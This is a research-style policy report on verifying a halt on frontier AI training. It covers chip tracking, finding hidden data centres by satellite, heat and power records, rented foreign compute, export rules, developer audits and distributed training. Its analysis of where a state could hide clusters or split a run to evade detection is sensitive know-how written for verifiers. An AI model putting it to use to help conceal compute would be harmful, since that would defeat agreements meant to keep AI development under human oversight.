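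Consolidation would be less disruptive for the largest owners than it sounds, because their chips are already in large data centres, where the main change would be the addition of inspectors and cameras. Scher and Thiergart point out that owners could keep their property and use it remotely, as people use cloud computing now. Universities, smaller companies and neoclouds would have to do most of the physical moving. The benefit for verification is that any sizeable group of AI chips found elsewhere after the deadline would itself be a violation.

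A device that Scher and Thiergart call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee could make some of these chips easier to track afterwards. It is a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year. But a technician needs physical access to a chip to fit the device, so it can't help track chips that nobody has found.

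Consolidation therefore deals well with owners who cooperate or never had anything to hide. It can also reduce the number of unexplained chips, perhaps greatly, because every neocloud that registers takes its machines out of the "other" category. The remaining chips would include smuggled ones, whose owners have already shown they can avoid paperwork, and any that a state had set aside for a covert project. The balance would give the approximate number of these chips but not their location.

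If total capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and inspectors tracked every new chip, 70% of capacity would have a reliable record after one year and 91% after two. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start of an agreement, because no new chips can be added to the hidden stock once tracking is in place.

Most hidden chips would keep working for several years, however. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a cache of old chips can do as much after three years as a cache 27 times as large could have done at the start. If a halt also restricted chip production, there would be fewer new chips to outnumber the old ones.

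Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures governments need to begin early. If growth has continued at its earlier rate, the stock of chips that a new register would have to include without verification roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and late November 2026.

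## Finding a hidden data centre from outside

A verifier who has counted the world's chips may know that 100,000 are missing but not where they are. If someone is training a model on them, the building that houses them draws a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, and outsiders can look for it without the owner's permission. Their chances of finding it depend mostly on its size. Satellite images can probably reveal a 100-megawatt data centre that nobody has tried to hide, but they are little help in finding a 1-megawatt one.

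### What a data centre looks like from above

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, so its cooling plant has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, day and night throughout training. Most of the outward signs of a data centre result from this power use and heat.

| Sign | How an outsider can observe it | What else looks similar |
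|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images, including free ones | Warehouses and factories |
| Substations and power lines | Satellite images with pixels of 50 cm or less | Any heavy user of electricity |
| Cooling plant | Images with pixels of 30 cm or less, to count the fans | Large offices, hospitals and factories |
| Heat | Thermal satellites, drones | Other industry |
| Steady electricity use | Utility records | Cold stores, smelters, cryptocurrency mines |

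Construction is the easiest of these to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages an analyst can follow from orbit: site clearing, foundations, steel framing, roofing, and the installation of cooling equipment and substations. Most projects take between 18 and 30 months from concept to commissioning. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites can reveal freshly cleared land. Their pixels are 10 metres across, so a building of 2,000 square metres fills 20 of them, which is enough to show the building but not what it is for.

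The study followed a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations. Satellite images are very good for checking a company's statements but less good for predicting what a building site will become. An image of the site from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows only some storage units and two fenced yards.

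Power equipment is more distinctive. An American substation is usually an open grey lot full of transformers and steel frames, but in China and the Gulf it may be inside a plain building. The Federation of American Scientists also examined xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the local utility had published the planned capacity of one large substation. From this, the Federation estimated that a newer substation of similar size could supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's announcement. Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, when the permits covered 15. The search found undeclared equipment, but the data centre's location was already public.

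Cooling plant gives the best idea of how much computing goes on inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation maps AI data centres, uses the formula

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the power that the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts work out the capacity of each unit from its type and from the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building implied about 212. Results are not usually that close, but Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

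Infrared images can show whether the equipment is running. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider them particularly promising for concealed data centres because AI chips produce so much heat. A 10-megawatt data centre in a building of 2,000 square metres would give off 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, about five times what the midday sun delivers to the roof. Scher and Thiergart add that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly.

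Until recently the available thermal images were coarse. The American satellite Landsat 8 has thermal pixels 100 metres across, so the same building would fill a fifth of one. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has 3.5-metre pixels, and the building would fill about 160. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images can show when a data centre starts operating, but it is a sales pitch to investors who already know where the data centre is. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research. Even a perfect thermal image would show only that a building gives off heat, and other buildings, such as bakeries, do too.

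The last sign, steady electricity use, is visible only to whoever has the meter readings. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a training cluster uses nearly the same amount around the clock. A verifier could ask the utility for its records or, as Wasil and colleagues mention, obtain data about the grid through espionage.

### Where detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten have tried to work out how small a data centre can get before these methods stop working. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems:

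- Preventing escape from the control regime: making sure that chips in monitored buildings do not break the rules.
- Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition: making sure that every new chip goes into a monitored building.
- Detecting hidden capacity: finding the existing chips that are somewhere else.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detecting hidden capacity, which is close to what the RAND framework calls 2B, is the first verification task to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors in a monitored building can check each chip and have the power cut off if they are still in doubt, so it hardly matters to them whether a violation takes 10,000 chips or 100. But a hidden cluster of 100 chips gives off fainter signs than one of 10,000 and could be in far more buildings. Yet by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, two of the eight proposals they compare, Aguirre's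 and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no measures for finding hidden capacity.

Their estimates for four sizes of data centre are as follows.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | If nobody is hiding it | If somebody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but a verifier can't rule it out |
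| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | A verifier can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

The third column explains the sharp drop below 10,000. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and the kind that data centres use are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of large towers beside a small building is unusual. The presence of a tower alone is a weaker sign, because 3% of the country's nearly six million commercial buildings is still well over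 100,000.

At 1 megawatt, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long boxes that also sit on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, the whole cluster fits into a 12-metre container, cooled by units much like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. A sharper camera would not help much, because nothing looks unusual. Aircraft and drones provide closer and more oblique views, but they have the same problem, and a state can refuse to let them fly over.

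Power records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Other businesses also use a lot of power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A 10-megawatt load stands out to a utility, but it could be many things other than a data centre. A 100-kilowatt load is typical of a mid-sized business with a lot of refrigeration, and the United States has millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

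Some data centres above 10 megawatts may also escape notice. Epoch AI describes a standard Amazon building that has no obvious fans outside and can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Its cooling system is hard to see from above, though Amazon wasn't trying to hide it. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space, but a verifier could not assume that every large cluster has a row of cooling towers beside it.

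The limit on what satellites can find depends on a site's megawatts, not its number of chips. If a new generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt building will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The target of 10,000 H100-equivalents suggested earlier for a long halt is already at the edge of what satellites can find, and that target will shrink as training methods improve. Satellite searches would therefore be most useful at the very beginning of a halt.

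### What Clymer's classifier proves

The claim that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts depends heavily on one piece of work, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

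This is weak evidence for a boundary at 10 megawatts. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might start to work at 4 megawatts or at 9. Four misses out of four don't establish that it usually fails on small sites, because a classifier that could recognise half of them would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites were in the sample, so it is unclear how much the 100% hit rate proves. By the one-in-twenty standard applied earlier to the nuclear inspectors' record, a perfect score on 10 sites is consistent with a true hit rate as low as 74%. That minimum rises to 90% for 30 sites and 97% for 100.

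They do not report the rate of false alarms either, which is at least as important for a search. A program that labelled every building a data centre would also have a 100% hit rate. To measure the false alarm rate properly, Clymer would have needed many buildings that are not data centres. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on 50 of them, its true rate could be nearly 6%.

To score the classifier, Clymer had to know which buildings were data centres, so his sample could not include any that a government had successfully hidden. This is the test's main limitation, and a bigger sample would not remove it. The result is encouraging for undisguised buildings, and the cooling argument gives a physical reason to believe it. But nobody knows how the hit rate would change if the owner expected satellite surveillance.

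### Sites that Epoch AI has mapped

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project, launched in November 2025, is the best public attempt to find AI data centres. The researchers start from news, company announcements, social media posts and other databases. For example, a New York Times report alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, which turned out to be in Madison County. They scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

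Next they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Building and air-quality permits often supply the remaining details, because diesel generators pollute the air and American authorities want to know how many there are. Mistakes still happen, as when the researchers took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and their model gave a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

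The project covered 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to Koopmanschap and Barten and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. It now lists 96 sites whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts, or about 157 megawatts per site on average. The largest by computing capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

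The capacity missing from the map may have increased, because the world's stock of chips was growing at the same time. In late 2025 the missing capacity was about 17 million H100-equivalents. If the total stock has since reached 60 million, as the earlier projection suggests, the missing 55% is 33 million. Very little of this is likely to be secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and those opened in 2024 or later, and it warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant compute.

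China is the biggest gap in Epoch AI's data. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese, according to Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a visualisation based on the data. Globaïa attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where companies are building. Officials in many countries don't put permits online, and Chinese substations are often under a roof, so some of the most useful evidence is unavailable. Epoch AI has nevertheless analysed individual Chinese sites. Its *AI data centers* summarises a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over five weeks at 40% utilisation.

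Most of the data centres that 404 Media's headline calls "hidden" are merely obscure. Their owners applied for permits, talked to investors or annoyed the neighbours. A government that wanted to hide a cluster would try to avoid all three, so Epoch AI's success is fairly weak evidence about the chance of finding one. The project could still help indirectly, because each site it identifies leaves verifiers with one fewer unexplained building to investigate.

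The Federation of American Scientists is much less optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding data centres from scratch. It considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to the task and says it may not be feasible even for the largest sites, those above 50 to 100 megawatts, because the buildings can be too generic. It also says automated detection is still mostly conceptual. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Clymer's test concerned whether a program can recognise a data centre in images of a particular building, while the Federation doubts that the right building can be found in the first place.

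Searching a whole country is also expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $140 million. Governments with their own satellites would not pay these prices, but they would still need a way to examine the images. A verifier could use free Sentinel-2 images to find new construction and buy sharper images of only those places, or begin with land near high-voltage lines. A program like Clymer's could then sort through the images, but false alarms would become the main problem at that stage.

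### Three hundred innocent buildings

Suppose a country has 30,000 buildings that could contain an AI cluster, and one of them does. Suppose also that a classifier never misses a real cluster and raises a false alarm on only 1% of the other buildings. Both figures are optimistic. If the verifier runs the classifier on all 30,000 buildings, it will flag the one with the cluster and about 300 others. The chance that any flagged building contains the hidden cluster is therefore about 1 in 301, or 0.3%.

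The classifier is still useful, since it lets the verifier set aside more than 29,000 buildings. But a government could hardly accuse a rival when each flagged building has only a 0.3% chance of being the hidden data centre, and a demand to inspect all 301 would look like a pretext for spying. If the false-alarm rate were 6%, which a test with no false alarms on 50 buildings cannot exclude, about 1,800 buildings would be wrongly flagged.

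A second source, most obviously utility records, can shorten the list. If one in twenty of the innocent buildings also has a large, steady electricity use that nobody can explain, 15 of them remain, and the chance that any given building on the list is the hidden data centre rises to about 6%. The list would shrink less if both methods tended to flag the same innocent buildings. A cold store, for example, has both prominent cooling equipment and a steady load. If utility records flagged three in ten of the innocent buildings, 90 would remain.

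Records of equipment sales lead to different errors. Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden data centres. Baker had earlier suggested monitoring purchases of equipment used to build and run them. A cold store buys refrigeration units but has no reason to buy hundreds of server racks. A verifier could also exclude every building on the list of declared clusters, since inspectors would visit those separately.

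Each extra filter also adds a chance of wrongly ruling out the hidden data centre. If satellites would flag it with a probability of 90% and utility records with a probability of 80%, requiring both lowers the probability of detection to 72%, assuming the two are independent. The loss is greater when the operator generates its own electricity, because the utility's records may then show nothing unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the main weakness of power monitoring. On-site generation may also become more common for innocent reasons, since American policy is encouraging data centres to bring their own generators.

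The verifier should therefore look for where the sources disagree as well as where they agree. A building with enough cooling for 10 megawatts but an electricity bill for 1 megawatt is more suspicious than a building where the two match. An on-site power plant may explain the difference, but a plant of that size has its own exhaust stacks, fuel deliveries and heat.

Inspectors need to do much of the work only once. After they have established that 300 buildings are dairies, hospitals and so on, those buildings need only occasional checks. If a twentieth of the 30,000 buildings are new or visibly altered each year, the same classifier will raise about 15 false alarms among them, which is manageable. But the verifier can't check only new or visibly altered buildings, because somebody could install a cluster in an old one without changing its exterior.

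### Underground, military and industrial sites

Factories are probably the hardest places to search from above. A large industrial plant already has heavy power lines, cooling towers and lorries arriving at all hours, so a computing cluster inside one would add little that an analyst would notice. An aluminium smelter may use several hundred megawatts, and another 10 could be within its normal variation, in which case its utility records would look ordinary. Production records could be more revealing, if the plant's output does not account for the electricity it uses.

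A state could also hide a data centre on a military base. Satellites can photograph a base as easily as any other place, but high fences, guards and backup generators are normal there. The government has a ready excuse for refusing visits, so checking what a suspicious building contains may be harder than finding it.

An underground cluster is hidden from view but still needs power and cooling. Ten megawatts of heat still has to leave through vents, pipes or cooling plant. Digging also produces tunnel entrances, roads and heaps of rock, which let analysts study Fordow from images. But they recognised some of the early signs only years later, and a mine entrance looks much like the entrance to anything else underground. Ground-vibration sensors can help, but Koopmanschap and Barten class them as tools for confirming a suspicion, because somebody has to place them near the site.

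The sea is a less likely hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It concludes that supplying power and cooling would be feasible but repairs would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many common faults need a technician to unplug or clean something.

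An underwater cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. Teague and colleagues calculate that the sea would usually disperse its heat too well for satellites to detect, and that a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, probably inside the country's territorial waters. Even then, the electrical hum it picked up might come from a wind farm or a ship. Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables a cluster would need, and radar satellites can follow a ship that has switched off its tracking signal. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would find it easier to hide a cluster underground or inside an ordinary industrial building.

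Their comparison supports the usual reply to worries about hidden sites, which is that construction and power supply are visible even when the computers are not. This reply is convincing for a new 100-megawatt site, which needs a major grid connection or its own power station and takes a year or more to build, while satellites pass overhead every few days. The images are archived, so an analyst who receives a tip can check what the site looked like before it had a roof. According to the Federation of American Scientists, images from that stage may even show how many rows of racks the builders planned.

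The reply is much weaker at 10 megawatts, because a connection of that size is ordinary for a factory and an existing building may need little visible work. Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and Russia agreed not to interfere with each other's satellite monitoring. If an AI agreement went further and banned deliberately hiding cooling and power equipment, a verifier who found a disguised cooling plant would have evidence of a violation without proving what was inside.

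## Rented, foreign and scattered compute

Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not who is using it. An image of a large site in the Malaysian state of Johor shows the cooling plant and the substation, and the operator probably advertises the site anyway. But the customers using the chips inside could be a local bank, an American AI company or a start-up in Shanghai. If a developer rents machines there during a pause, the verifier can see the building but still has to find out who is renting the machines.

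### Who knows what in a rental

A rented training run can involve four companies. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 chips for three months. It signs a contract with a reseller, which has bought a block of capacity from a cloud provider. The provider owns the servers but keeps them in a building that belongs to a fourth company.

| Party | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
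| Developer | The model, the data and the total compute from all suppliers | Little that matters here |
| Reseller | Who signed and paid, for how many chips and how long | What the chips compute, or whether the customer is acting for someone else |
| Cloud provider | Which account uses which machines, and how hard they work | Who is behind the reseller's account |
| Data-centre owner | The tenant's name, floor space and power use | The tenant's customers |

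In colocation, the arrangement in the last row, companies lease space for their own servers in a shared building. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) says that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity, and that landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. Even with the owner's full cooperation, inspectors could get a list of tenants without learning which of them was training a model.

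The cloud provider is in the best position to notice a large run. According to Tan's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), providers generally say they don't monitor what customers do, partly to protect privacy, but they have the technical means to do so. Without reading any code, a provider can see that one account has held 10,000 chips for weeks, and that the chips run near full load day and night and exchange a lot of data. That pattern suggests training, but it doesn't show whether the training is permitted.

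A compute provider doesn't necessarily know how many chips a developer rents in total. If a developer rents 4,000 chips from each of five providers, each provider sees a medium-sized customer, and only the developer's own records show all 20,000 chips.

### Chinese companies on rented chips

American export rules have kept Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips since 2022, and many have rented them abroad instead. Tan wrote in May 2026 that such rentals were legal under American law, even when the data centre was in the United States. None of these companies had promised to stop training, so their rentals are evidence of how little outsiders can see, but not necessarily of deceit.

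| User | Provider or place | Reported or agreed | Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | November 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwell | 17 months |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | December 2025 | 15,000 B200 | 11 weeks |
| Tencent | Nscale, in Indonesia | December 2026 | 6,000 GB300 | 6 months |

The first two rows come from Tan. The third comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report about Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips. The times assume that each chip counts as 2.5 H100s and runs at 40% utilisation.

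INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI for finance and science on a cluster owned by an Indonesian operator. *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article in Telepolis that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the cluster consisted of 32 Nvidia GB200 systems in a deal worth up to $100 million. Each system holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. The operator bought them only after it had found its Chinese customer. A chip register would have listed all 2,304 with the correct owner and address, and a chip balance would have shown no chips missing.

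Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. It would have had to be about 28 times as large to repeat the largest runs of 2025 in 90 days. Tencent's two leases are larger, each exceeding the search target of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Together they come to about 52,500, enough for 10^26 FLOP in under eight weeks if a single run could use both. Neither provider would need to know about the other's contract.

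Other cases have no published size. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and that at least eleven Chinese entities with state links have sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds. Chinese companies probably rent compute in the United States too, but there is much less information on this. Tan thinks they prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

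The American government now disputes that all these rentals were legal. In November 2026 BIS, the export-control agency, said that a 2023 rule already required a licence for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, in BIS's view, this includes chips in a third country if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. On this reading, a cluster bought for a single Chinese tenant might have needed a licence all along. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable.

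*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents around 670,000 H100-equivalents of US compute through the cloud if press reports are accurate, but stresses that nobody knows the true figure. It also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that gave about a million. According to the IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's compute by about 60%.

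IFP's estimate is lower. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian news report, quotes IFP as estimating that data centres abroad would supply 24% of China's total compute by the end of 2026, with three quarters of that 24% in South-East Asia. This would mean that rented chips add about 32% to China's domestic compute, roughly half the increase that IAPS calculates. IFP and IAPS may be counting China's own chips differently. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips are in ordinary commercial data centres, and analysts' estimates of how many serve Chinese customers differ by about a factor of two.

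### Rules for identifying the customer

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed "know-your-customer" rules for American cloud providers. Providers would have had to verify who was using their servers to train AI models, much as banks verify who opens an account. Shah and Feldman describe the proposal as effectively dead.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes special authorisations for trusted data-centre operators, who would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did impose many of the same customer checks as conditions of individual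 export licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over rentals by letting it regulate remote access directly. The agency had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and the bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. IAPS warns that the Senate's version covers customers who rent bare machines but not those who train on a managed service, where the cloud provider runs the software for them.

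BIS then acted without the new law. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the centre provides more than a set amount of compute to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo.

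The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this to 758 H100s, which would need about 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings.

The most useful part for a verifier is the requirement that chip sellers obtain evidence of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't supply it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027. Systems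 that only recommend products or content are exempt, so someone would have to check that exempt machines do nothing else.

If BIS enforces it well, the rule could reveal rented clusters less than a tenth the size of the 10,000-chip search target. But it was written for export control. It does not cover data centres in the United States, and it covers only customers from the listed countries, so it would not reveal it if OpenAI were renting a cluster in Malaysia. BIS would also have no duty to share what it learns with other governments.

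The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

The rule is already changing behaviour. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, citing Reuters, reports a warning from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that losing overseas capacity could stretch the time between major models from six months to more than a year. Tencent is considering moving up to half its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. This shift may slow Chinese AI but would also make Chinese compute harder to verify, because a chip made in China may leave records only there. Tan makes the related point that American agencies can legally collect intelligence from American cloud providers about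 their foreign users.

Host governments could ask for the same information under their own laws. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that they may be able to compel companies on their territory to disclose data. So far, their rules mostly concern hardware. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for sending American AI chips on to other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures would improve a chip balance and help explain large electricity loads, but they would not identify who was training unless Malaysia also asked for customers' names.

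### Auditing one developer

A verifier checking a single company can start from the company's side of the contract. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. With so few large suppliers, an auditor could ask each of them directly what it had provided, just as financial auditors ask a company's banks to confirm its balances. The auditor could then calculate

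unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours supplied − chip-hours spent on declared uses

A contract with a supplier missing from the declaration would be the clearest finding. Small discrepancies in chip-hours are harder to interpret. A developer renting a million H100-equivalents for 90 days has 2.16 billion chip-hours, so a 1% discrepancy is 21.6 million chip-hours, equal to 10,000 chips running the whole time. Broken machines and idle reservations could easily account for 1%, so the auditor would need logs from the suppliers to rule out a hidden run.

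Payment records provide a second check, since suppliers missing from the contract files may still appear in bank statements. But the amounts may look small. Clark estimated that renting hardware for 10^26 FLOP would cost about $104 million, which is 0.5% of a $20 billion annual compute budget. A financial auditor might reasonably ignore a discrepancy of that size. Auditors verifying restraint would have to set their tolerance in chip-hours and trace even small payments to unfamiliar hosting companies.

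Invoices also arrive late. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP before the auditor saw the first monthly bill. Suppliers usually want a contract before they set aside large blocks of capacity, so an auditor who sees contracts when they are signed has a better chance of finding a run before it finishes.

The audit would have to include affiliates, meaning subsidiaries, joint ventures and other companies under the same control, because any of them could sign a lease in its own name. Investors are more difficult to cover, because several of the largest investors in AI developers own data centres and could let a developer use their machines without sending a bill. The auditor would need to ask which outside clusters the developer's staff can log in to, and whether anyone has copied the developer's model weights there.

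A developer's compute can be hard to count even when the arrangement is entirely open, as with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft sells products that run on OpenAI's models. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from these products as its own and did not pay for the compute, so an audit of OpenAI's payments alone would have missed that compute. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such capacity could change its figures for a developer's compute by around 10% to 25%.

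Even a thorough audit is limited to the companies it covers. It would probably miss a cluster that a government lent for free, or a new company that former employees had founded with a copy of the weights. It would also depend on foreign suppliers answering the auditor's questions. This kind of audit is much less useful for checking a state, which can pay its own agencies from a secret budget and order domestic companies not to cooperate.

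### One run across many sites

A developer could also divide a single run among several sites, owned or rented. The usual way of training makes this difficult. Groups of chips each process different data, then average their corrections to the model before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each site needs a connection of at least 160 gigabits per second to send the set within that time.

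Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training). It works as follows:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. It trains that copy on its own share of the data for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. It sends out the difference between its new copy and the old one.
4. The project averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site for another round.

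In the original experiments, which used eight groups of chips and models of up to 400 million parameters, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, that would reduce the average traffic from 160 gigabits per second to about 0.3.

Public projects have since used methods of this family over the ordinary internet.

| Run | Published | Model and data | Training compute | Share of time spent computing |
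|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | November 2024 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion words or word parts | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | About 83% across three continents |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion words or word parts | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 94% |

The compute figures use the standard approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter for each word or word part in the training data. Covenant-72B's developers described it as the largest run of its kind, but it used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest frontier runs of 2025, and half the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

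The last column understates the efficiency lost by spreading out training. It counts only the time that chips spend waiting for the network, but model copies that train separately also diverge, and the merged model may then learn less from each FLOP. Google researchers reported in 2025 that this second loss grows with the number of copies and shrinks as models get larger. They tested models of up to about 10 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

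Reinforcement learning is easier to divide up. Much of the work is the model attempting tasks, which separate machines can do with only occasional updates to the weights. In May 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way on computers contributed from around the world, starting from an existing open model. A pause that covers reinforcement learning is therefore easier to evade with scattered compute than one that covers only the first stage of training.

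Scher and Thiergart think that distributed training seriously weakens any rule that exempts small sites. They expect that a party breaking an agreement would spread its training run across smaller sites because large ones attract attention, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. In their example, 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each would finish 10^26 FLOP in 41 days with the 30% efficiency loss they think a state would accept, compared with 29 days without it.

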